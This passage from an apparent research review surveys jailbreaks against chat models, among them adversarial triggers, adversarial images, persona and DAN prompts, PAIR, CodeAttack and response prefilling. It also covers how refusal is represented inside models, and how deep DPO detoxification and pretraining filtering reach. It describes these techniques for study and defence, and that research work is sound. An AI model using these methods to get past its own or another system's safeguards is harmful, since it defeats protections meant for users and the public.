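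Brute force had already solved every test case, so a perfect search would have solved them all. ARCA solved 11.1 percent and GBDA 3.1 percent. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they reached only 30.6 and 9.5 percent. The test used GPT-2 and harmless target words, since brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. But a search that misses most of the known solutions on GPT-2 can hardly show that Vicuna is safe. Vicuna's 8 percent is a lower bound, and the true rate is probably much higher.

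Carlini and colleagues found a better attack by switching from text to images. Gradient methods work much better on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, while a token can only be swapped for another token. They attacked four chat models that accept images and got them to produce the toxic target in every test. One of them, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to a Vicuna model whose weights Mini GPT-4's developers had left unchanged. So the training that had apparently protected Vicuna from text triggers did not protect it from images.

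The same attack also overcame a refusal. A model that had declined to explain how to get away with murder began to give advice, though rather poor advice, when the researchers added an adversarial image. In another example, a model asked for a vile letter to a neighbour wrote a polite one, but produced a stream of abuse once an adversarial image was added. Both examples were selected, and an image may put a model into internal states that no text could produce. But they show that one attack method can cause both toxic language and compliance with a request the model had refused.

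From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text searches would also break aligned models. Stronger searches did follow in 2023.

### Resistance after preference training

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used one of these stronger searches, an adaptation of the 2019 method that tries to make the model begin its reply agreeably instead of targeting the harmful text itself. Earlier work had led people to believe that a trigger found on one chat model would generally work on others. They tested this on 13 open models. Six had safety training with RLHF or DPO (two sizes each of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, and two versions of Starling), and the other seven did not. They ran each search for up to 24 hours and used a classifier to measure how much the trigger raised the share of harmful replies.

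Triggers found on the models without preference training worked on some of the models with it, but they had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 or Gemma, or on one version of Starling. Triggers found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't work on the 13-billion-parameter one, and vice versa. By contrast, the 2019 trigger kept nearly all its effect on a GPT-2 three times as large. Even triggers found directly on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

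Models that had learned to refuse from examples were much less resistant to attack. The clearest example is a copy of Llama 2 Chat that Meade and colleagues made by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 on conversations with Llama 2 Chat's replies. Without an attack, the copy gave harmful replies to 0.2 percent of the requests in five test collections, compared with 0 percent for Llama 2 Chat itself and about 1 percent for Starling. Yet the search began to break the copy within its first few steps, so the fine-tuning had passed on Llama 2 Chat's refusals but not its resistance to attack.

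Vicuna broke just as quickly, although ARCA's success rate against it had been only 8 percent the year before. Carlini and colleagues wanted toxic words rather than the harmful answers that Meade and colleagues wanted, but the change suggests that a weak search was a major reason for the earlier result.

The models also differ in their developers and training data, so this comparison can't establish that RLHF and DPO give protection that ordinary fine-tuning can't. OpenChat 3.5, which had no preference-based safety training, also resisted triggers found on other models. Meade and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that triggers transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a proprietary model with preference training, although they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They tested a single attack and don't claim that no working triggers exist for Llama 2. If the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem hold,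 some prompt will work, but finding it may take far longer than a day.

Other kinds of jailbreak may transfer more easily. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) mentions that some jailbreaks researchers found on small open models also worked on frontier systems. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

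In the fine-tuned models that Meade and colleagues tested, a trigger found with 25 harmful requests worked about as well on requests for hate speech, a subject the search had not used. The GPT-2 trigger had needed a suitable last word and produced abuse about whatever group that word named. The later triggers didn't depend on a subject in the same way, so they look less like context that makes certain text likely and more like something that switches off refusal in general, as one would expect if refusing is a separate choice.

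### Personas and the old toxicity test

Giving a chat model a persona can make it more toxic, without any search for an adversarial prompt. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) told the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to speak exactly like one of 90 characters, from named politicians to "a bad person". They gave this instruction through an API setting that applies it to the whole conversation. They then asked the model to say something bad about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and separately had it continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

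For the questions about subjects, the toxicity figures below are based on the highest Perspective score among five replies. The probability of responding is the share of requests for toxic text that the model did not decline.

| Persona | Toxicity about subjects | Probability of responding | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
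| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

The continuation tests nearly repeat the 2020 experiments on a chat model. By default, ChatGPT was far less toxic than InstructGPT, which averaged 0.234 on a similar spread of prompts in OpenAI's tests a year earlier. With the "bad person" persona, ChatGPT averaged 0.42, about the same as InstructGPT with an instruction to be offensive (0.400). Perspective's scoring may have changed between the two studies, so small differences are not meaningful. But a few words of context appear to have cancelled all the improvement in ChatGPT's default behaviour, just as hostile prompts did with detoxified GPT-2.

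The other two columns show that a persona can also weaken refusal without much change in how toxic the answers are. The persona "a normal person" made ChatGPT nearly three times as likely to respond to requests for toxic text, but barely changed the toxicity score. Personas of businesspeople raised the probability of responding to 0.52, with a toxicity of only 0.15. Taking on almost any character seems to have lowered h(x), the previous section's notation for the probability of declining, but the language became very toxic only if the character was hostile. The two failures are therefore separable, even though they can occur together in one model.

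### How much effort a jailbreak takes now

Official evaluators and developers now measure how difficult a jailbreak is in hours of expert work or in money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer biological misuse requests. The second system took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute still found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it tested.

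Protection varies even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the same institute, puts it at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not automatically better protected. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to attacks. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

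FAR.AI tested four frontier models in July 2026 with a program that combines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $58 across all the domains tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other weakly defended model. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. A skilled attacker who learned from each attempt would probably do better.

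Much of this resistance comes from outside the chat model, such as from the classifiers Anthropic adds to detect dangerous exchanges. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that participants in a public contest had found one universal jailbreak against an earlier version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next version. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The product is now much more secure, but these results are little evidence of whether the model behind the classifiers has become harder to override.

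OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring the model alone. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training methods. As with detoxification, repeated attempts would raise an attacker's chances, but monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying, a risk that GPT-2 users in 2020 did not face.

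Developers search for such failures on a scale early researchers could not have matched. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

### Which view the attacks favour

Automatic searches work on both kinds of model, but this may not mean that both fail for the same reason. The same family of methods also breaks sentiment classifiers, which have no unwanted behaviour to suppress, so the searches may exploit a weakness common to most neural networks. The persona experiment is better evidence of a shared failure, because it used the 2020 prompts and got the same result from a model with much more safety training.

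The case for treating these as two problems is strongest for attacks that act on refusal. A trigger can also work on unrelated requests, and a bland persona can make a model more willing to respond without making it much more toxic. These effects are hard to explain if the context only makes toxic words more likely. Neither has a counterpart in the GPT-2 experiments.

The performance of preference-trained models counts against any simple version of the single-failure view. Models that learned to refuse from examples, like the detoxified models of 2020, behave well by default but fail easily under attack. Llama 2 Chat, which had preference training, resisted the same search much better. A defender of the single-failure view could reply that this training reduced the odds of unwanted output further, and that 24 hours of searching was too short to reverse the effect.

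A direct test would be to run a modern search against GPT-2 detoxified with DExperts or another method. These search experiments all used untreated GPT-2 models, and Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM against triggers found without it. If a modern search broke DExperts as easily as it broke the copy of Llama 2 Chat, that would strengthen the comparison between detoxification and refusal learned from examples, but it would not explain why preference-trained models resist.

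## Whether training removes the unwanted behaviour or bypasses it

Lee and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to find out whether training removes a behaviour or only bypasses it. They applied DPO to the detoxification problem of 2020, so their experiment is the closest link between the two periods.

### Where GPT-2 keeps its toxic words

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. For each token it holds a vector of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to this vector. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons, each with two vectors of its own. The key vector k determines when the neuron becomes active, and the value vector v is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream x:

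output of the block = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The activation function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values near zero. When x points in a similar direction to kᵢ, their dot product is large and the neuron adds a large multiple of vᵢ.

Each neuron's value vector v makes some words more likely and others less likely. Leaving aside what later layers do, a neuron with activation m multiplies a word's next-token probability by exp(m × e · v), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, where e is the model's vector for that word. If the exponent is 3, the factor is about 20. Halving the neuron's activation reduces the factor to about 4.5.

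To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe, a linear classifier applied to the residual stream of the last layer. The training data were about 560,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, and the probe correctly classified 94 percent of the held-out comments. The probe is a single direction in the space of residual streams, and Lee and colleagues picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. One of them promoted obscenities, another promoted words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical", and another promoted "disgrace" and "coward".

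These vectors contribute to toxic output. On 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that elicit extremely toxic text, GPT-2's average Perspective score was 0.453. Subtracting one of the toxic value vectors from the last layer lowered it to 0.305.

### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues made the answer pairs for DPO by prompting GPT-2 with Wikipedia sentences. The better answer in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the worse one was a continuation that they used PPLM to steer towards toxicity rather than away from it. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. By then, average toxicity had fallen from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model had become only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

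Training hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The difference was an offset in the residual stream reaching those neurons, which shifted it fairly consistently away from the toxic key vectors. This made its dot products with those vectors smaller and the neurons less active.

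The offset came from many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a small negative activation rather than zero, so it still adds a tiny negative multiple of its value vector. DPO had shifted these value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset. The negative activations reversed these shifts, so together they produced the offset. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led to these many small changes, because it discourages a large change in any one place.

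They then made seven of the toxic key vectors ten times longer. Average toxicity rose to 0.458, just above its starting level, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before.

This last step shows that the toxic value vectors still worked after training. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing them. Lengthening a key vector amplifies whatever activity the neuron has left but doesn't cancel the offset, so the same edit might also have made untreated GPT-2 more toxic, and the comparison doesn't include that case. The close match between 0.458 and 0.453 also depends on the number of vectors chosen and how much they were lengthened. The edit isn't a jailbreak, because it requires access to the weights.

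GPT-2's output probabilities are a simpler sign that the behaviour survived DPO. The obscenity that had been the most likely continuation of "she's full of" was still the third most likely after training.

### The correction by Yang and colleagues

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether the toxic neurons account for the drop in toxicity. The team included Andrew Lee, the earlier study's first author. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then, in each model as it was before DPO, they set selected neurons to their average activation after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works by lowering the toxic neurons' activation, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of its effect.

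The table gives average toxicity for the 256 neurons most closely aligned with each model's toxicity probe. The scores come from the Detoxify classifier rather than Perspective, so they can't be compared with those of Lee and colleagues.

| Model | Untreated | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
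| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

In GPT-2, DPO lowered the score by 0.335, and the 256 neurons alone lowered it by 0.080, about 24 percent of DPO's reduction. In Llama and Gemma, the neurons had almost no effect.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. In each model, between 52 and 58 percent of the neurons added less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the others added more. Toxicity fell because the reductions were slightly larger in total than the increases. Some reductions came from neurons whose value vectors point away from toxicity and that had become more active. Lee and colleagues had not considered this group. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the neurons that added less toxicity, the untreated models became about as mild as the DPO-trained ones, and in two cases milder.

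They also imitated DPO without any training, by changing the activations of about 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each. They raised a neuron's activation if its value vector pointed away from toxicity and lowered it if the vector pointed towards toxicity. In all four models this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO had, but the score for overlap with real Wikipedia text was somewhat lower.

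The correction removes the most memorable part of the original account, in which a few toxic neurons stay intact while training steers around them. The broader claim, that DPO left the ability to write toxic text in place, still stands and even looks stronger, because many tiny adjustments are unlikely to erase an ability. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might expose them. This is a prediction, because they lowered toxicity in untreated models but did not try to raise it again in treated ones. Nearly unchanged weights don't prove much by themselves either, since the same small changes were enough to halve the toxicity score. The best evidence that the ability survived is still that the toxic behaviour came back in GPT-2.

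### Two kinds of training with the same score

The training method may also affect what remains in the model afterwards. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) detoxified two chat models in two ways. One was fine-tuning on counter-narratives, which are replies that answer a hateful remark with reasoned objections. The other was reinforcement learning, with a hate speech classifier supplying the reward.

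Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduced toxicity by similar amounts. On 5,549 prompts that Perspective rated as toxic, the toxic share of RedPajama 3B's continuations fell from 0.13 to 0.09 with fine-tuning and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning. For Falcon 7B, it fell from 0.10 to 0.08 with either method.

To see how each model used the prompt, Scalena and colleagues estimated from gradients how much each prompt token influenced each generated token. They scaled these influences a₁, a₂, a₃ … to add up to one and computed their entropy:

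H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

The entropy H is zero if all the influence comes from one token, and ln 12, or about 2.5, if twelve tokens contribute equally. Fine-tuning raised the entropy, so the model's replies depended more evenly on the whole prompt. Reinforcement learning barely changed it, and a few prompt tokens still strongly influenced the reply.

That fits the idea that reinforcement learning changes a model's output while leaving most of its internal processing alone. But the measure can't show what either model could still produce. The evenness after fine-tuning might also arise simply because counter-narratives follow a standard pattern, and a reply that calls a remark offensive need not depend much on the remark's details. The study is short and preliminary, and is useful here mainly as a warning that two models with nearly the same toxicity score may have changed in different ways.

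### Refusal and harmfulness as separate signals

Work on refusal has used much the same tools. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes computing this direction by subtracting a model's average internal state after harmless requests from its average after harmful ones. Adding the direction while the model processes a harmless prompt makes the model decline it. Later work, also cited in *HARC*, argues that refusal involves several directions, so the 2024 finding should not be taken to mean that refusal depends on one direction alone.

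The direction resembles the toxicity probe in form, but what it represents is unclear. Chat models refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could represent harmfulness, refusal, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two by collecting harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared the model's internal states in these cases with its states when it refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.

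The result depended on the token examined. At the last token of the user's request, the model's representation of a harmful request that it later answered still resembled those of other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the markers that close the user's turn, it resembled those of requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model declined showed the opposite pattern. So the model seems to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming refusal just before the answer begins. Zhao and colleagues' slides report that in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, which means they are nearly at right angles.

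Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt leads to a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. After the request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

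This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, since its effect was the reverse of a refusal. The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. In a second example, with a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably promotes words of refusal such as "No", rather than making the model judge the bomb to be harmless, as the answer would literally mean. If so, part of what looks like a decision to refuse may just be a tendency to begin the reply with certain words.

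Some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which flags a prompt if the model's internal state at the end of the request resembles its state for harmful requests. The detector caught 75 percent of the persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. The harmfulness signal also remained after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj likewise found in *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) that some models with altered weights comply with a request but still rate it as harmful when asked.

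### Which signal a jailbreak suppresses

Chua and colleagues measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN prompts assign the model a persona. PAIR uses a second language model to reword a request until the target model answers it, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The table shows the pattern in Llama.

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt | Both signals during the response |
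|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Weak |

Only DAN fits the account in which the model represents the request as harmful and complies anyway. With PAIR and CodeAttack, the harmfulness signal was low from the start, as expected if rewording or code made the request look harmless. Of the causes Wei and colleagues proposed, competing objectives seems to explain DAN, and mismatched generalization seems to explain CodeAttack. PAIR may be most similar to a user lying about the purpose of a request.

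The PAIR result is also hard to explain with the simple account of refusal, because PAIR's prompts produced a high refusal signal and the model still answered them. Either the refusal direction doesn't determine on its own whether the model refuses, or the measurement, which the table reports for one late layer, misses something. Chua and colleagues don't resolve this. In their abstract, they state that jailbreaks suppress one signal or the other, but in their list of contributions they mention only refusal.

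They also tried to repair the connection by fine-tuning the models so that harmful requests and harmful responses would activate both signals together. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0 to 9.2 percent in Llama and from 63.2 to 13.3 percent in Qwen. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples of refusal reduced Llama's rate to 15.7 percent, and worked slightly better than the new method against PAIR. The new method had a clearer advantage in limiting over-refusal: on one test of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Llama refused 3.5 percent, compared with 23.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The new method helped little against CodeAttack, whose success rate fell from 35.0 to 29.0 percent, because the method can only strengthen a signal that is already there.

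A more controlled study of personas supports the DAN result. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and put both into the same role-play prompts. The twins let them measure how strongly a model distinguishes harmful from harmless when everything else is nearly equal. Let r be the average difference between the internal states for harmful and harmless requests without role play, and d the same difference with it. The fraction that survives along the original direction is

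ρ = (d · r) / (r · r)

A value of 1 means that role play has left the distinction intact, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction.

When role play had turned a refusal into an answer, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the response. Most of the distinction was therefore present while the model processed the request but largely gone by the time it began to answer. When the model still refused, ρ at those later tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The distinction weakened a great deal in both cases, and ρ ended only modestly higher for refusals than for answers.

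Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing difference back at the start of the response. In the best settings, this restored refusal for every one of these requests, which shows that the internal state there affects the outcome. They chose the settings on the same requests they used for the test, so the 100 percent refusal rate is optimistic. In later experiments, similar edits also made models refuse more harmless requests. For one part of the role play, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. If an edit makes a model refuse nearly everything, we can't learn much from it about how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

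### How far this resembles self-diagnosis

In 2021, Schick and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 could often tell toxic text from harmless text, although it wrote toxic text itself. A chat model that detects a harmful request and then answers it seems to be in the same position. In both cases the model contains the information needed for better behaviour, but its output doesn't reflect it.

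Self-debiasing depended on GPT-2's information about toxicity, and Zhao and colleagues' detector likewise depends on a chat model's information about harm. Removing that information to get rid of the unwanted behaviour would therefore mean losing a defence as well.

But the 2021 experiment asked a model about a finished sentence, and GPT-2 failed because nothing in its training connected the answer with what it wrote next. Refusal training builds such a connection, and the prompt weakened it in the role-play experiments. A persona prompt could not have done that to GPT-2, which had no learned refusal to weaken. GPT-2 treated with DPO is closer to a refusal-trained model, since it had been trained to avoid toxic words. However, Lee and colleagues describe a shift in the residual stream that applies to many kinds of prompts, and they found no separate signal for refusing.

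The model also recognizes something different in each case, since self-diagnosis concerned the words of a text and the signal at the end of a prompt concerns a request. The signals that Chua and colleagues found during the response are closer to self-diagnosis, because they respond to harmful content as the model produces it. The parallel is therefore strongest after a jailbreak has worked. It doesn't extend to CodeAttack, where both signals stayed weak throughout and the model showed little recognition of harm.

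"Recognition" overstates what these measurements show, because a linear classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests if they differ consistently in vocabulary. The harmless twins reduce this problem but don't remove it. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote the twins by hand and had no independent check of their quality.

### Keeping the text out of pretraining

Gehman and colleagues asked in 2020 whether further training could ever make a language model fully "forget" the toxic text from its pretraining. If such training only masks a behaviour, the obvious alternative is to prevent the model from learning it. The largest test of this alternative concerns dangerous knowledge rather than toxicity.

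O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They filtered the training data to keep out biological knowledge that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A program first searched every document for a list of technical terms. The stricter filter dropped any document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

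The tests were multiple-choice, so a model could beat chance without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four options would have scored 46 percent, compared with 25 for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge appeared unaffected.

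One study compared filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the internal activity associated with such text. The two worked about equally well against ordinary questions, but they differed when the researchers trained the models further. Filtered models still resisted this further training after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the text that the filter was meant to exclude. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

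The most informative comparison used further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with models of the same size and design. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, and the model could answer the biology questions again. The articles had not taught it the answers, so the answers must have been in the weights all along, and circuit breaking had only bypassed them. The same training changed nothing in the filtered models, which indicates that the knowledge was absent from their weights.

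Even so, the filtered models could use information in the prompt that they had not learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking did better on this test because it interfered with the model's use of the abstract, and combining the two methods defended against more attacks than either alone. None of the models resisted an attack that combined further training with the abstract.

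These results are about what a model knows, not whether it refuses requests. The filtered models had no chat training and were not given requests to refuse. A jailbreak can still overcome refusal in a model that never learned how to do something dangerous, but it is less harmful because the model's answer is poor.

### Why toxic text may be worth keeping

Toxicity is harder to filter out of training data without losing something useful. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a 2023 study of how the choice of pretraining text affects language models, found that removing toxic documents made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. This held for two large collections of web and other text. A safeguard would need some of the same information that makes toxic output possible.

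In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They cite Lee and colleagues as a major inspiration. They reasoned that if later training bypasses toxicity anyway, a model might as well represent it clearly so that a safeguard can find it.

Their argument is about geometry. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Write vᵢ for the unit vector of concept i. Li and colleagues define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

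Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with a harmless concept, subtracting one unit of toxicity also shifts that concept by 0.8. With an entanglement of 0.1, the shift is only 0.1. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a pattern's entanglement was high when the pattern was rare in the training data and fell as it became more common.

For the full experiment, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then trained a toxicity probe on each of the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. With 25 percent 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on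 average, a small but statistically clear gain. More heads also reached a high accuracy, which matters because the safeguard acts only on the most accurate ones.

The safeguard was inference-time intervention, which shifts the activity of 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes, much as PPLM did but without computing new gradients for every token. Before the intervention, more 4chan text made the models more toxic, as expected. With the intervention, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text increased, up to a point, and then rose. Models trained on some toxic text also kept more of their general ability for a given reduction in toxicity. Li and colleagues warn that 25 percent is far too much and that they included it only to be sure of finding the best amount.

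DExperts supports the same conclusion, since most of its improvement came from the anti-expert, its model of toxic text. Having a good model of toxic text seems to make such text easier to avoid.

The two studies make opposite recommendations mainly because they address different threats. Li and colleagues assume a developer who controls the model and applies the intervention every time. O'Brien and colleagues assume someone who downloads the weights. That person could leave out Li and colleagues' intervention and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data. The kind of material also matters. A model needs many documents to learn a laboratory technique, which has few uses outside its field. It can easily pick up a few insults from any prompt, and it has to understand them if it assists a moderator. Filtering therefore seems better suited to specialized facts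 than to tone, although neither study tested both on the same model.

### What would show removal

Failing to find a prompt that elicits a behaviour is weak evidence that training has removed it, because the search may have missed one. Examining the network isn't decisive either. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 were easy to find but explained at most a quarter of the effect of training. A probe that still detects toxicity after training doesn't prove that the model would write toxic text, since the model could use that information only to avoid it.

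The experiments of O'Brien and colleagues suggest a better test, which compares a treated model with one that never saw the material. Suppose someone trains both models further on the unwanted text until each reaches the same level of the unwanted behaviour. Then compute

R = training needed by the treated model / training needed by the model that never saw the text

R is close to 0 if the treated model relearns the behaviour almost at once, which means the behaviour had survived, and close to 1 if the model has to learn it from scratch. The safeguards that failed within a few hundred steps would have an R of a few percent at most when compared with the filtered models that withstood attack for 10,000 steps. This figure is rough because the attacks come from different studies. The test should also include training on text unrelated to the behaviour, such as the Wikipedia articles, because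 a model that recovers the behaviour this way can't have learned it afresh.

For toxicity, the test would have to compare a GPT-2 trained from scratch on filtered text with copies detoxified by DPO and by further training on non-toxic documents. The nearest evidence so far is that GPT-2 detoxified with DPO became toxic again when seven of its key vectors were stretched, with no new training. This is strong evidence that DPO did not remove the toxicity, but it doesn't show whether further training on non-toxic documents, the 2020 method, removed any more of it than DPO did.

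For refusal, it is hard to say what the comparison model would be. Refusal training is meant to stop a model from, for example, telling burglars how locks work, without erasing that knowledge. The comparison model would have to help with harmless requests without ever having learned to help with harmful ones. No filter on the pretraining data would produce such a model, because much of the willingness to comply comes from the later training that makes a model follow instructions, as InstructGPT's response to requests for abuse suggests. A developer could in principle detoxify a model by never showing it toxic text, but could not prevent jailbreaks by leaving out the examples that teach it to be helpful.

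## Where in the response the safeguard acts

PPLM and DExperts adjust the probabilities of every token a model writes, whereas refusal training can succeed by changing only the opening of a response. If someone else supplies the opening, a safeguard that acts at every token still affects the rest of the response, but one that changes only the first few tokens' probabilities does not. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero and all the later tokens a probability of one, so it always completes the answer if someone supplies the first token.

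Context can override even a safeguard that acts at every token. PPLM intervened before each token, yet it barely reduced GPT-2's toxicity on the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. PPLM was therefore shallow in the loose sense that context could override it, but not in Qi and colleagues' sense of acting mainly on the first few tokens. Llama 2 Chat is closer to the reverse. It resisted day-long searches for universal triggers better than most models, but it often continued a compliant answer when given the first five tokens.

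### Measuring the change token by token

KL divergence can show where in a response training has changed a model. At position k, the divergence of a chat model from its base model is

Dₖ = Σ p_chat(v) × ln(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the response so far. Suppose the base model gives refusal openings a total probability of 0.02 and the chat model gives them 0.96. If we lump all other openings together, D is about 3.6. At a later position, where the two models give the same word probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52, D is less than 0.001.

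Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote to 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. For both pairs, the two models' predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens of an answer than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

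The divergence between the base and chat models reflects everything that chat training changed, including style. Qi and colleagues note that earlier work found a similar fading difference in text unrelated to safety. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The divergence shows where the two models differ, but an experiment on the opening of the response is needed to show that this difference makes the chat model safe.

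### What the opening determines

Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to the 330 instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma's chat version began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then tried starting the responses of the base models, which had no safety training, with refusals. GPT-4 rated each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

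The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the instructions. The rate fell to 14.4 percent when the response had to begin with "I apologize" and to 2.1 percent when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening lowered the rate for the base version of Gemma from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Both models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal is seldom followed by help. A developer could therefore make a base model look almost as safe as a chat model by teaching it a few opening words.

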